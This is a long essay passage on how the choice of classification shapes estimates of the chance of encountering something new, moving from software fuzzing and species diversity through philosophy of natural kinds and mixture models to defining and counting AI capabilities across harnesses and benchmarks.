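With the monitoring tool, it is unusually clear whether two inputs are of the same kind. Böhme requires that the same input always belong to the same species, and the tool applies the same test to future inputs as to past ones. The tester therefore doesn't have to decide how to extend the classification to a new case, whereas the traveller does when she meets a panda. But the tester still has to choose which property to classify by, and Böhme says that this choice encodes the aim of the test.

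In Böhme's main example, the fuzzer AFL tested an image-processing library, libjpeg-turbo. Each species was a combination of a path and whether the input caused a crash. After 12 hours, AFL had tried 63.6 million inputs and 447 species had appeared exactly once, which gives a Good-Turing estimate of about 7 in a million. After 24 hours, it had tried 124.8 million inputs and there were 95 such species, so the estimate had fallen to about 0.8 in a million. No input had caused a crash. He calls the estimate the "residual risk" because it is an upper bound on the chance that the next input will reveal a fault.

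His argument for the bound is an instance of the inequality above. "Crash or no crash" is a coarser classification than one that records both the path and whether the program crashed. No input has crashed the program yet, so a crash would be new on the coarser classification and therefore on the finer one. The probability that the next input causes a crash is therefore at most the probability that it is of a new kind on the finer classification.

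The bound is tighter for some units than for others. Böhme reports the estimate for paths, and the same record of 124.8 million inputs can also be used to calculate it for two extreme choices of unit.

| What counts as one kind | Singletons | Good-Turing estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Crash or no crash | 0 | 0 |
| Path, with or without a crash | 95 | 0.00000076 |
| The exact input, if no two are identical | 124.8 million | 1 |

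The bound in the last row is true of any program, so it is useless for assessing a particular one. A tester who relied on the first row would conclude that a crash is impossible. Laplace's rule for two outcomes avoids an estimate of zero and gives a crash a probability of about 8 in a billion, which is 95 times lower than the estimate for paths. The two figures don't conflict, since most new paths need not end in a crash, but a client who asked for "the residual risk" would get a very different impression from each.

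The middle row is one choice among several. AFL groups together paths that use the same connections in the code about equally often, and Böhme follows its terminology in calling each group a path. Counting exact paths would give a finer classification, so the number of singletons would stay the same or rise. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018), a roadmap, also leaves open what counts as a species. It mentions the case where each species corresponds to a mutant, a copy of the program with a small deliberate change that a good test should detect. One input may detect several mutants, so these species overlap and do not form a classification in the sense used so far.

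Two classifications can also give the same estimate while counting different events as new. A crash on a familiar path would be a new combination of path and crash, but not a new path. Since no crash has occurred, both classifications have the same 95 singletons and therefore the same estimate. The true probabilities of the two events probably differ little here. If crashes had a probability above about 2.4 in a hundred million, there would have been a more than 95% chance of seeing at least one in 124.8 million independent inputs.

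However, the inputs are not independent. AFL keeps the inputs that reached new paths and generates variations on them, so the probabilities of the species change during the test. Böhme acknowledges this and argues that the effect shrinks as discoveries become rarer. Early on, it can be large. In one of his checks, AFL had reached 70.5% of the program's statements after ten minutes, and the extrapolation for five minutes later was 71.7%, but the true figure was 83.3%. Later forecasts were much closer, and a one-day forecast made after the first day was off by less than 1.5 percentage points.

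### Degrees of similarity

All these estimates treat two observations as either the same kind or different kinds. Merging two singletons can therefore lower the Good-Turing estimate from 0.2 to 0, even if the case for merging them was only slightly better than the case against. In 2012, Tom Leinster and Christina Cobbold proposed a measure of diversity that allows for partial similarity. It gives each pair of species i and j a similarity Z_ij, usually between 0 (completely dissimilar) and 1 (identical).

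If p_i is the share of species i in the community, its *ordinariness* is

(Zp)_i = Z_i1 p_1 + Z_i2 p_2 + … + Z_in p_n.

This is the average similarity between a member of species i and an individual chosen at random from the whole community. A species has high ordinariness if it is common or if it resembles species that are common. *Representational Rényi heterogeneity* (2019) derives the Leinster-Cobbold measure by putting ordinariness into an older formula for diversity:

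D = [Σ p_i (Zp)_i^(q − 1)]^(1/(1 − q)).

The number q determines how much weight rare species have, and at q = 1 we take a limit. If distinct species have zero similarity to each other and q = 0, D is the number of species.

In the ten observations, the five kinds have shares of 0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. With q at 0 and no similarity between kinds, the diversity is 5. If kinds 3 and 6 have a similarity of 0.5, each has an ordinariness of 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.15 and contributes 0.1/0.15, or two thirds, to the total, so the diversity is 4.33. If their similarity is 1, the diversity is 4, the same as if we had merged them. Raising the similarity from 0 to 1 therefore moves us gradually from the split classification to the merged one.

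This measure describes how varied a community is, not the probability of a new kind, but we can adapt the leave-one-out idea to it. We set aside each observation in turn and score its novelty as 1 minus its similarity to the closest remaining observation. Suppose kinds 3 and 6 have a similarity of 0.5 and other pairs of kinds have none. The single observations of kinds 3 and 6 then score 0.5 each, and the other eight score zero because each has an exact match. The average is 0.1, halfway between the earlier estimates of 0.2 with the two kinds separate and zero with them merged.

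That average is an expected degree of novelty. It would also be 0.1 if one observation in ten were completely new and the rest familiar, so we can't use it to settle a bet on whether the next animal will be new. For that we need a threshold. If an animal counts as new when nothing on record is at least 0.6 similar to it, the estimate is 0.2, and with a threshold of 0.4 it is zero. The estimate again jumps suddenly, but a threshold does not require a transitive same-kind relation, so the traveller can use it even for the long row of colour samples.

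A biologist still has to determine how similar the species are. *Maximizing diversity in biology and beyond* (2015) lists several sources for these similarities, including genetic comparisons and the proportion of evolutionary time that two species shared before they diverged. Where such data are lacking, she can use taxonomy. *Decomposition of the Leinster-Cobbold Diversity Index* (2022) considers a scheme in which each step from species to genus, genus to family and family to order adds a distance of 0.25. Equal steps are easy to work with, but genera of beetles and birds probably don't all cover the same amount of variety.

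*Entropy and Diversity* (2020) also describes a method that measures the similarity of two species as the proportion of traits on a list that both have or both lack. This brings back the problem of Carnap's irrelevant predicates. If a crow and a magpie agree on three of four traits, their similarity is 0.75. Adding four more traits, of which they agree on only one, lowers it to 0.5.

Even with a well-founded measure of distance, someone must still choose a scale. *Representational Rényi heterogeneity* converts a distance d into a similarity of e^(−ud), where u sets the scale. Suppose kinds 3 and 6 are at a distance of 1 and all other pairs are so far apart that their similarity is negligible. The diversity is then 4.05 if u is 0.1, 4.46 if u is 1, and almost exactly 5 if u is 10. Nearby kinds count as almost identical when u is small, and nearly all kinds count as distinct when u is large,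 so choosing u has much the same effect as choosing between species and genus.

Some researchers use the measure to improve the classification. The procedure in *The Leinster-Cobbold diversity index as a criterion for sub-clustering* (2025) splits the most diverse cluster in a set of data, then recalculates the diversity of the whole classification. This can reveal a cluster that is too broad given the chosen similarities, but it can't show that those similarities were a good choice.

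The measure also starts from a finite list of species, with a share for each and a similarity for each pair. A panda isn't on the traveller's list until she meets one. To estimate beforehand her chance of meeting an animal unlike any on record, she would need a measure of similarity that already covers animals she has never thought of, and some idea of how often they occur.

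## What could make one classification the right one

A traveller who measures how similar animals are must first decide which respects of similarity matter. Philosophers have long asked whether facts about the world settle this choice. A *natural kind* is a kind whose boundaries reflect structure in the world, so that we can use what we know about some members to draw inferences about others. If natural kinds exist and we can find them, we have more reason to base the novelty probability on the classification that follows them than on any other.

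Medicine is useful for comparing the proposals because doctors group diseases in several ways. Suppose a clinic has seen 20 patients. Thirteen had a cough and fever, eight from influenza, four from pneumococcal bacteria and one from tuberculosis. Five had diarrhoea, four from norovirus and one from the parasite Giardia. Two had jaundice, one from hepatitis A and one from gallstones. The clinic prescribed rest and fluids for the three viral infections, drugs for the two bacterial infections and the parasite, and surgery for the gallstones.

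The clinic's next patient could be Ann or Ben. Ann has a cough and fever from a virus the clinic has never recorded, and she needs only rest and fluids. Ben has back pain because tuberculosis has infected his spine.

| How the clinic groups patients | Counts so far | Good-Turing estimate | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By symptom | 13, 5, 2 | 0 | old | new |
| By cause | 8, 4, 4, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.2 | new | old |
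| By treatment | 13, 6, 1 | 0.05 | old | old |

### Similarity, natural properties and mechanisms

The American philosopher W. V. Quine started from psychology. In a passage that Evolving Thoughts' *Evolution Quotes* (2012) reproduces, he describes a sense of similarity as one of our animal endowments. He thinks natural selection presumably produced it, to the extent that it fits the regularities of nature and helps us predict. People revise this sense as they grow up, and science eventually replaces it with standards based on theories.

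On this view, a doctor may first group patients by their coughs and later by their microbes. Her estimate from the same 20 patients then rises from 0 to 0.2. The second estimate is better justified because it is based on science that predicts more, but it is still provisional, since future science may group patients differently.

Quine (1969) also pointed out that if a predicate is projectible, its complement, which applies to everything else, need not be. Ravens support predictions about other ravens, but things that aren't ravens have very little in common. "New disease" is also a complement, since it means any disease not in our records. Even if every recorded disease is a good basis for prediction, a doctor who learns that a patient has an unrecorded one can predict little about how it will develop. The Good-Turing estimate doesn't require new diseases to resemble each other, because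 it estimates only how often they turn up, not how dangerous the next one will be.

David Lewis, another American philosopher, looked for the answer in the properties themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to David Lewis's Metaphysics* quotes his remark that any two things, whether perfect duplicates or utterly dissimilar, share infinitely many properties. Sharing a property therefore doesn't make two things alike, and most properties make no difference to what causes what. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, Lewis argued that accounts of laws, causation and much else need a far smaller set of properties, which he called natural.

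If Lewis is right, a novelty estimate can rest on a miscount that nobody can detect. Suppose one of the eight influenza patients had a different virus that the clinic's test can't distinguish from influenza. The clinic would then have five singletons instead of four, and the estimate should have been 0.25. Lewis also allowed that naturalness may come in degrees. A strain of influenza, influenza itself and viral infection could all be natural to some degree, so his theory does not determine how finely the clinic should count.

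The American philosopher Richard Boyd described many kinds as clusters of properties that a mechanism holds together. Members usually have most of the properties, but no single property has to be present in all of them. In tuberculosis, for example, coughing, weight loss and night sweats tend to occur together because the same bacterium causes them, although some patients lack one or more. On Boyd's account, Ben does not have a new disease but Ann does, because a mechanism absent from all the earlier patients produced her symptoms.

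But mechanisms also exist at several levels. Hepatitis A and gallstones both turn the skin yellow by causing the pigment bilirubin to build up in the blood. If we count that as the mechanism, the two jaundiced patients belong to one kind and the estimate falls from 0.2 to 0.1. Microbes also change over time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* notes that evolution makes it hard to tell when a new species has become distinct from its ancestor, and a doctor has the same difficulty with a new strain of influenza.

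### Several classifications, or one for each purpose

The British philosopher John Dupré argued that many classifications that cut across each other are equally real, so there is no single correct one. He called this view promiscuous realism. The clinic's three estimates could then all be right, because they are probabilities of different events. This fits the way doctors work, but the clinic would still need a way to choose which estimate to report. Dupré does not hold that every possible grouping is real, so he also needs some reason to exclude artificial kinds such as grue.

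Another proposal is to choose the classification that suits the decision being made. A manager who orders supplies wants to know whether the next patient will need a treatment that the clinic has never given, so she should use the third row of the table. A health officer watching for outbreaks should use the second row.

A purpose can settle what "new" should mean, but it does not tell us which past patients to count together when estimating the probability of a new event. For that, we still need kinds that support prediction. If each cause has one treatment, a patient who needs a new treatment must have a new cause, so the manager can learn something from the classification by cause even though she doesn't care about causes. It may even serve her better than the clinic's treatment groups, because those change whenever the clinic changes its policy, while causes such as influenza stay the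 same.

### Titelbaum's circularity argument

It seems natural to look for those kinds in the evidence, as scientists do. Titelbaum argues that this leads in a circle. His argument has seven steps:

1. Evidence sometimes favours one hypothesis over another when the evidence and hypotheses are logically independent.
2. People can sometimes tell that it does.
3. They can tell this only if they can tell that certain properties are special.
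4. Which properties are special is an empirical question, and the evidence does not entail the answer.
5. People can therefore answer that question only if they can already tell which answer the evidence favours.
6. Steps 3 and 5 form a circle, so nobody can tell either thing.
7. There are therefore no cases in which evidence favours a hypothesis and people can tell that it does, which contradicts steps 1 and 2.

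Step 3 follows from his theorem about exchanging predicates. Steps 1, 2 and 4 are premises, and at least one of them must be false. A doctor might defend grouping illnesses by cause on the grounds that patients with the same bacterium have responded to the same drug. But this record supports a prediction about the next such patient only if "has the same bacterium" is already a projectible predicate.

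A reasoner might adjust her list of special properties and her views about evidence together until they fit. Titelbaum asks whether this process always leads to the same result. If the result depends on where she started, then what her evidence favours depends partly on her. If it doesn't, then what her evidence favours depends partly on the process, which must treat some properties differently from others because it would turn a list with "grue" in place of "green" into the same final list.

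A rationalist rejects step 4 and says that we can know by reason alone which properties are special. Titelbaum objects that nobody has explained how. We may be entitled to assume that nature is regular, but we can't infer from this which regularities to expect. We also can't simply prefer simple properties to complex ones, because biologists use "bilaterally symmetrical" without difficulty, and it is complex if we define it by a fin on the left and a fin on the right. On existing theories of what makes a property special, such as Lewis's, we learn from experience which properties are special.

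An externalist rejects step 2. In this view the evidence does favour some hypotheses, and people may reason in ways that match it, but they can never tell that they are doing so. Titelbaum gives the example of Roxy, a scientist in Lavoisier's time whose evidence favours neither the oxygen theory nor the phlogiston theory. She imagines experiments on which the theories disagree and predicts that each will come out as the oxygen theory implies. Because oxygen is a natural kind, the externalist must call her predictions justified. After enough of them, she may conclude that the oxygen theory is correct because it makes so many correct predictions, although she hasn't performed any experiments. Titelbaum admits that committed externalists have replies to cases like this, but their view would still be of little use to a clinic that has to publish an estimate.

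Titelbaum prefers to reject step 1. As a subjectivist, he thinks that evidence favours a hypothesis only relative to something like a person's prior, so two doctors with the same 20 records may reasonably give different probabilities that the next patient has a new disease. If their starting points differ enough, they may even have to disagree to be rational. On this view there is no single correct novelty probability, which fits the earlier calculations, where the observer had to supply θ, α and the same-kind relation.

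Quine's proposal does not avoid this result. Titelbaum imagines a rational species whose senses group things differently from ours. Early in its science, the same evidence would favour different hypotheses for its members than for us.

### Inferring kinds from features

Statisticians have a method that seems to avoid choosing the kinds in advance. They record features of each observation and let a *mixture model* infer the groups. The model assumes that each kind produces features with its own probability distribution, called a component, and that the whole population is a blend of them:

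f(x) = p₁f₁(x) + p₂f₂(x) + … + p_k f_k(x).

Here p_j is the share of kind j in the population, and f_j(x) is the probability density of feature x among members of that kind. When a new observation arrives, Bayes' rule multiplies each kind's prior probability by the density of the observed feature under that kind. If the priors come from the Ewens rule, a new kind is always one of the options, and statisticians call the resulting model a Dirichlet process mixture.

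Suppose a blood test has results between 0 and 40. Six patients belong to a group centred on 10 and four to a group centred on 20, and the next patient's result is 13. With θ = 1, the prior probabilities are 6/11, 4/11 and 1/11 for a new disease. Assume that results within a disease follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a standard deviation of 1. At a distance of 3 from the centre, its density is about 0.0044. For a new disease, which could produce a result anywhere in the range, the density is 1/40, or 0.025. The second group is too far away to matter, so the probability of a new disease is

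(1 × 0.025)/(6 × 0.0044 + 1 × 0.025) ≈ 0.48.

The probability still depends on other choices, even though nobody had to decide whether this patient matches the earlier ones. Raising the standard deviation from 1 to 2 lowers the probability to 0.06. Keeping the standard deviation at 1 but replacing the bell curve with a double exponential distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, gives a probability of 0.29.

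The probability of a new disease also depends on which features the clinic records, because a patient may match a group on one measurement and differ on another. Suppose the doctor adds body temperature, which has a standard deviation of 0.5°C in the first group, while a patient with a new disease could have any temperature from 35°C to 41°C. If temperature and blood results are independent within each disease and the patient's temperature is exactly average for the first group, the probability of a new disease falls from 0.48 to 0.16. If the temperature is 1.5°C from that average, the probability rises to 0.95.

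*CliPS* (2026), a paper on this kind of clustering, lists as an advantage that the prior lets users specify the typical shape of a cluster. This is useful to someone who knows the shape, but anyone else still has to choose which events count as the same kind, now by choosing a shape.

### How people detect new categories

People judge novelty from both counts and features. In *None of the above*, Navarro and Kemp (2017) tested whether people do so as these models predict. In 1991, the psychologist John Anderson had proposed that people categorise objects by a rule equivalent to a mixture model with the Ewens rule as its prior, and he set θ at about 2.3.

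In Navarro and Kemp's first experiment, 200 online workers saw lists of insects from 29 imaginary traps and used a slider to estimate the probability that the next insect would belong to a new species. The lists covered every way of dividing up to six insects among species. Adding an insect of a familiar species lowered the estimate by an average of 9.2 percentage points, and adding one of a new species raised it by 7.5. The Ewens rule with a fixed θ can't produce the increase, because the probability it gives a new species falls with every observation.

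The second experiment used another 200 workers and traps of twelve insects divided among two to ten species. Each extra species raised the estimate by about 7.3 points. Moving one insect from a common species to a rarer one lowered it by about 0.9 points, even though the numbers of insects and species stayed the same. An observer who is uncertain about α would also respond to such moves, because uneven counts are evidence for a larger α. In one version of the model with θ at zero, counts of 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 and 2 give a novelty probability of 23%, and counts of 7, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1 give 36%. The model with uncertainty about both parameters fitted the answers best. Its squared errors totaled 0.014 across the 32 sets of counts, compared with 1.147 for the Ewens rule with a fixed θ.

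In *Finding hidden types*, Navarro (2013) found a similar effect with marbles. Participants saw samples from seven bags of 100 marbles and guessed how many types each bag contained. The average guess was 4.35 when the first sample had four marbles of each of three types, and 6.38 when it had ten of one type and one of each of two others. Everyone's last sample was six marbles of a single type, but 47% of those who had seen uneven samples thought the bag held other types, compared with 25% of those who had seen even ones. They had evidently used the earlier bags to form an expectation about the last. Whether that was reasonable depends on whether the bags are of the same kind, which the marbles don't determine.

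In all of these tasks, the experimenters supplied the kinds. An insect's species was a code such as GX12, and each marble carried a symbol. In their third experiment, Navarro and Kemp also tested the effect of resemblance. They showed 399 people pictures that varied along one dimension, with nonsense names for the categories, and asked whether a final picture belonged to a named category or a new one. Participants chose "new" 47% of the time when the picture was close to the nearest familiar one and 71% of the time when it was further away.

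Adding pictures to a distant category still made people less likely to choose "new", although they hardly ever assigned the final picture to that category. A fourth experiment, with 394 people, found the same effect with all but one of the earlier pictures hidden, which ruled out resemblance as the explanation.

These experiments support the view that people combine a prior based on counts with a judgment of resemblance, but they don't show that people find the right kinds. Navarro and Kemp chose the dimension along which the pictures varied, and their model assumes that each category is normally distributed along that dimension. They also don't strongly claim that any of their models is the correct standard for categorising things.

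### Why more data may not reveal the number of kinds

Even a large sample may not correct a poor choice of prior for the number of kinds. Miller and Harrison (2013), in *Inconsistency of Pitman-Yor process mixtures for the number of components*, begin with genetic data from 216 impala, an African antelope with two subspecies. Software based on a Dirichlet process mixture had been used to infer the number of populations from these data. Miller and Harrison proved that such inferences can fail even when the model has the right family of shapes. If a population has a finite number of components and the observer keeps θ and α fixed, the probability of the true number does not approach 1, however much data arrives. The result covers the Ewens rule and the two-parameter rule, and many common shapes, including the normal distribution.

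*A simple example of Dirichlet process mixture inconsistency* (2013) fits a Dirichlet process mixture to data from a single normal distribution. Although the model's clusters have exactly the right shape and spread, the probability it assigns to there being only one cluster goes to zero as the data accumulate.

The trouble comes from how the prior divides observations between clusters. Suppose 100 observations form exactly two clusters. Under the Ewens rule, the chance that one of the clusters has a single member is about 20%, while the chance that each has 50 is 0.4%. Putting one observation in a cluster of its own therefore lowers the prior probability only slightly, and it often barely changes the model's fit. In simulations with four true components, Miller and Harrison often found tiny extra clusters beside four large ones.

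These extra clusters do little harm if we only want to predict features, and Miller and Harrison stress that the models are excellent for that purpose. A model with the wrong number of diseases could still give a doctor an accurate probability that the next blood result will exceed 30. But the extra clusters matter when we estimate the chance of something new, because the Good-Turing estimate depends entirely on singletons. If the model wrongly put three of the 216 impalas each in a cluster of its own, the estimated chance of a new population would rise by 3/216, or about 1.4 percentage points.

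Miller and Harrison suspected that the problem could persist even if the observer were uncertain about θ. But Ascolani, Lijoi and colleagues showed in *Clustering consistency with Dirichlet process mixtures* (2022) that this uncertainty can solve the problem for a class of finite mixtures. Another remedy is to use a finite mixture and put a prior directly on the number of components, which also works in the long run if the assumed shape of the components is right.

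The remedy fails when the assumed shape of the components is even slightly wrong. Cai, Campbell and Broderick (2020), in *Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components*, proved that under mild conditions the probability of any particular finite number of components then goes to zero as the data grow. More data makes the mismatch between the true shape and the assumed one easier to detect, and the model adds components to reduce it. If the user sets a maximum number, the inferred number typically reaches it. On real gene-expression data, Cai and colleagues found that the inferred number kept increasing with sample size.

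Methods that tolerate small mismatches between the model and the data help in some cases. *A theoretical framework for M-posteriors* (2025) describes simulated data with three skewed clusters. A standard model with normal components found five clusters, while a version that gave outlying points less influence found the correct three. *Robust Model Selection for Discovery of Latent Mechanistic Processes* (2026) tests another such method on two skewed clusters. The method did well when both clusters were equally skewed, but when one was more skewed, it split that one into several. To choose how much mismatch to tolerate, we need to know roughly how irregular a single kind can be.

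### Four tests of a proposed kind

None of these approaches starts from the evidence alone, but we can still compare classifications once someone has proposed them. Titelbaum's circle concerns a person whose evidence stays fixed. He allows that gradually adjusting to new evidence may produce accurate results in the long run, even from a poor start.

**The right classification might be the one that best predicts new cases.** The philosopher Muhammad Ali Khalidi says that scientists revise their categories until the members share important properties, including projectible ones. We can test a classification by fixing it, waiting for new patients and predicting something that we did not use to sort them. Suppose 60 of 100 new patients recover within a week. Someone who predicts recovery for everyone is right 60 times. If the classification puts 60 patients in one group, of whom 54 recover, and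 40 in another, of whom 6 recover, someone who predicts recovery only for the first group is right 88 times. A kind like grue would pass this test until its date arrived, so success is evidence for a classification only against the rivals we have tried.

**Members share a cause.** The evidence for the cause should be independent of the features used for sorting. If a doctor groups patients by their coughs, a laboratory can check whether they carry the same microbe. The 13 in the clinic don't, since they include cases of influenza, pneumococcus and tuberculosis. A group without a common cause may still give good predictions for a while, but its mix of causes can change with the season or the town.

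**Members respond alike to intervention.** Doctors can test this by assigning treatments at random and comparing the results within each group. Classifying by response may divide a kind that has a single cause. Some strains of tuberculosis resist the standard drugs, so patients infected with the same bacterial species need different treatments. A clinic deciding which drugs to stock should separate resistant cases from the rest, even if a historian of the disease would not.

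**Independent judges sort cases alike.** To test this, we can have two doctors classify the same patients without consulting each other, then compare their agreement with what chance would produce. If each doctor randomly puts 90% of patients in group A and the rest in group B, they will agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a common measure, is observed agreement minus chance agreement, divided by one minus chance agreement. Observed agreement of 91% would therefore give a kappa of only 0.5.

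Agreement about the rare cases matters most for a novelty probability. Suppose two doctors sort the clinic's 20 patients by cause and agree about 16 of them, or 80%. One doctor thinks each of the other four has a disease that appears only once, and he estimates the chance of a new disease at 0.2. His colleague regards those four as unusual cases of the common infections, so he has no singletons and estimates the chance at zero. The other tests can't settle the disagreement directly, because a kind with one member has no second member to predict, to share its cause or to respond to the same drug.

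## Whether AI capabilities are kinds

Suppose a regulator wants to know how likely it is that the next AI model will have a capability that no earlier model has shown. Before she can apply one of the rules above to a record of past models, she has to decide whether two successes show the same capability or different ones, much as the two doctors had to decide which patients had a separate disease.

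### What it means to have a capability

Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, begin by asking whether a man called Kevin can tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. One correct answer could be luck, so he has to succeed reliably. A mistake in poor light doesn't show that he lacks the ability. Even a long run of correct answers proves little if he has memorised the labels on these vases.

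Harding and Sharadin's definition covers all three cases by taking into account whether the model is trying to do the task. Roughly, a model can do a task if, under some conditions, it reliably succeeds when it tries. These conditions include the wording of the prompt and the settings for generating text. A model counts as trying to add, for example, if addition explains its output better than any other activity does, so the definition doesn't assume that models have intentions.

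We can change the input to test whether a correct output is evidence that a model can add. If a prompt asks for 23 + 34 and the output is 57, replacing 23 with 24 should change the output, but rewording the question should not. If the prompt instead says to output 57 whatever the question, the output is still correct for 23 + 34, but it stays at 57 when we change the numbers, so it isn't evidence that the model can add.

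The evaluator sets aside the outputs that fail this test and looks at how often the rest are correct. Suppose a model gets 100 questions, refuses 60 and answers 36 of the other 40 correctly. It would score 36% on an ordinary benchmark, but it succeeds in 90% of its attempts. Harding and Sharadin think that training a model to refuse harmful requests mostly reduces how often it tries and leaves the underlying capability in place. If someone later finds a prompt that gets around the refusals, the capability the regulator sees is not new.

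A model that never tries, whatever the prompt, is a harder case. Perhaps it would still succeed if it tried, but we would naturally say that it had lost the ability. Harding and Sharadin suggest that they could amend the definition to require that some action practically available to the model would lead to success.

A bigger limitation for counting kinds is that the evaluator must specify the task before applying the definition, by deciding which questions belong to the task and what counts as success. Rewriting 23 and 34 in Roman numerals doesn't change the question if the task is addition, but it puts the question outside the task if the task is adding numbers written in ordinary digits. The evaluator can use the definition to determine whether a model has a given capability, but not whether two tasks need one capability or two.

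*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts this definition, but other recent work uses different ones. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) describes a capability as an underlying quantity that explains success across tasks, where having more of it always helps. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) describes it as a stable pattern of performance across groups of similar test questions. These definitions can classify the same model differently. If a model succeeds with one unusual prompt and fails with all others, it may have the capability by Harding and Sharadin's definition, but it shows no stable pattern of success.

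### The model and its harness

The core of a language model is a function that takes a piece of text and scores every possible next fragment. Other software chooses among the fragments, stores notes or runs tools. Developers call this software scaffolding, or a harness when they use it to run a test. Harding and Sharadin identify the model with the core function, but they regard this largely as a convention. They think it makes sense to count any feature of the scaffolding as part of the model if evaluators hold it fixed in every test.

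ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports how much the choice can matter. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar games without instructions, scored by comparing the number of actions a model needs with a human baseline. In September 2026, ARC Prize tested Astra, OpenAI's new flagship model, with two harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

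| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Changing the harness matters more than changing the amount of reasoning. Going from no reasoning to the maximum adds 27.5 points in the Standard harness, while switching harnesses with no reasoning adds 61.5. The best run with the Provider Adapter was also cheaper, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

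OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described a similar effect in July. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages as the record grew. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the record instead, the score rose to 38.3%.

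ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models under the same minimal conditions, and the Provider Adapter harness to show how well a model does with the features its developer designed for it. Harding and Sharadin's account favours the Provider Adapter for deciding what a model can do, since they would look for the conditions that suit each model best. But they say that especially complex scaffolding may create a new model. ARC Prize tested Astra in a third harness, where it could write and run its own code, and described the results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

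If the regulator says that a model has the capability when it scores at least 90%, Astra has it with one harness and lacks it with the other. The number of observations also depends on whether she records Astra once, as a model, or twice, as a model with a harness. She has to make the same choice throughout the record. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that a widely quoted comparison, 99.9% for Astra and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, used different harnesses. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%.

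### One ability or many

Researchers can also look for capabilities in benchmark scores. If models that do well on one benchmark also tend to do well on another, the two may depend on the same ability. *AI Cartography* (2026) describes two extreme possibilities. In one, each benchmark measures a separate ability, unrelated to the others. Many leaderboards rest on this assumption, according to the paper, and if it were true, every new benchmark would test a new capability. In the other, a single ability explains everything the benchmarks have in common, so no new benchmark would test a new capability.

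Factor analysis, a method from psychology, models the correlations between scores using a small number of hidden quantities, called factors. A benchmark's *loading* is the strength of its relation to a factor. With only one factor, the expected correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their loadings.

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) applied the method to 156 models and 10 benchmarks, and found a single factor that accounted for 75% of the variance. Every loading was above 0.76, so the expected correlation between any two benchmarks is at least 0.58.

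In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) found eight factors in the scores of 60 models on 44 tasks. They gave the factors names such as "Domain QA" and "Social & ethical judgment".

The two results are compatible. The 44 tasks include summarising, dialogue and legal texts, so they may vary in ways that the 10 benchmarks do not. The researchers also used different rules for when to stop adding factors. Maimon and colleagues required their factors to explain 85% of the variance, among other criteria, and they don't claim that eight is the only correct number.

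Even if we agree on the number of factors, the scores don't determine what those factors are. Suppose two uncorrelated factors, x and y, each with a variance of 1, explain a set of scores. Then (x + y)/√2 and (x − y)/√2 are also uncorrelated, have the same variance and explain the scores equally well. If x is knowledge and y is reasoning, we could instead describe models by the sum and difference of the two. Statisticians usually choose the version in which each task depends on as few factors as possible. That makes the factors easier to interpret, but the other versions fit the scores equally well, so the choice is a preference, like our preference for "green" over "grue".

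A factor may also reflect the sample of models more than the tasks. Shoe size and vocabulary are correlated among children aged four to twelve because both increase with age, but the correlation would almost disappear among eight-year-olds alone. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) predicts that the dominant factor in benchmark scores will similarly be a proxy for model size. If so, a strong general factor would show that larger models are better at most things, but not that the same process produces all their successes.

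The Epoch Capabilities Index takes the idea of a single ability furthest. Epoch AI, a research organisation, uses it to summarise a model's results on many benchmarks in one number. The index relies on item response theory, which infers a test-taker's ability from the difficulty of the questions answered correctly. In Epoch's version, a model with capability θ has an expected score of

1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − d)))

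on a benchmark with difficulty d, where a is a positive number that measures how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones.

Suppose a is 1 and two models have capabilities of 1 and 2. Their expected scores are 73% and 88% on a benchmark with a difficulty of 0, and 27% and 50% on one with a difficulty of 2. The formula predicts a higher score for the second model on every benchmark. This lets Epoch compare models that took different tests, as long as results from other models connect the tests. But an index with one dimension cannot represent a new kind of capability. If a model could suddenly do something that no other model could, it would look slightly more capable overall, or its score on one benchmark would fit the formula badly.

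Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, show that the results depend on the chosen theory of capability. They tested seven open models on eight tasks and analysed the same answers in four ways. Average accuracy and item response theory ranked the models in mostly the same order. But one model with equal accuracy on two tasks received a lower ability score on the task with easier questions.

The other two analyses estimated named skills. One attributed poor results on a film recommendation task only to weak social reasoning. The other also allowed for weak world knowledge, and its estimates of social reasoning were markedly higher. A regulator who asked which models had shown social reasoning could therefore get different lists from the same model answers.

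### Applying the four tests

The tests proposed for diseases were successful prediction, a shared cause, a similar response to intervention and agreement between independent judges.

Factors predict performance fairly well. Maimon and colleagues report that their factors extend to datasets not used to find them, and that they can estimate a new model's profile from a small selection of tasks. Benchmark names are a poorer guide. GPQA and TriviaQA are both question-answering tasks, but GPQA fell under a factor for graduate-level reasoning and TriviaQA under one for comprehension of long documents. A task about summaries and one about arithmetic shared a factor, which the researchers attribute to the exactness both require. If the regulator sorted tasks by their stated subject, her groups would not match these factors.

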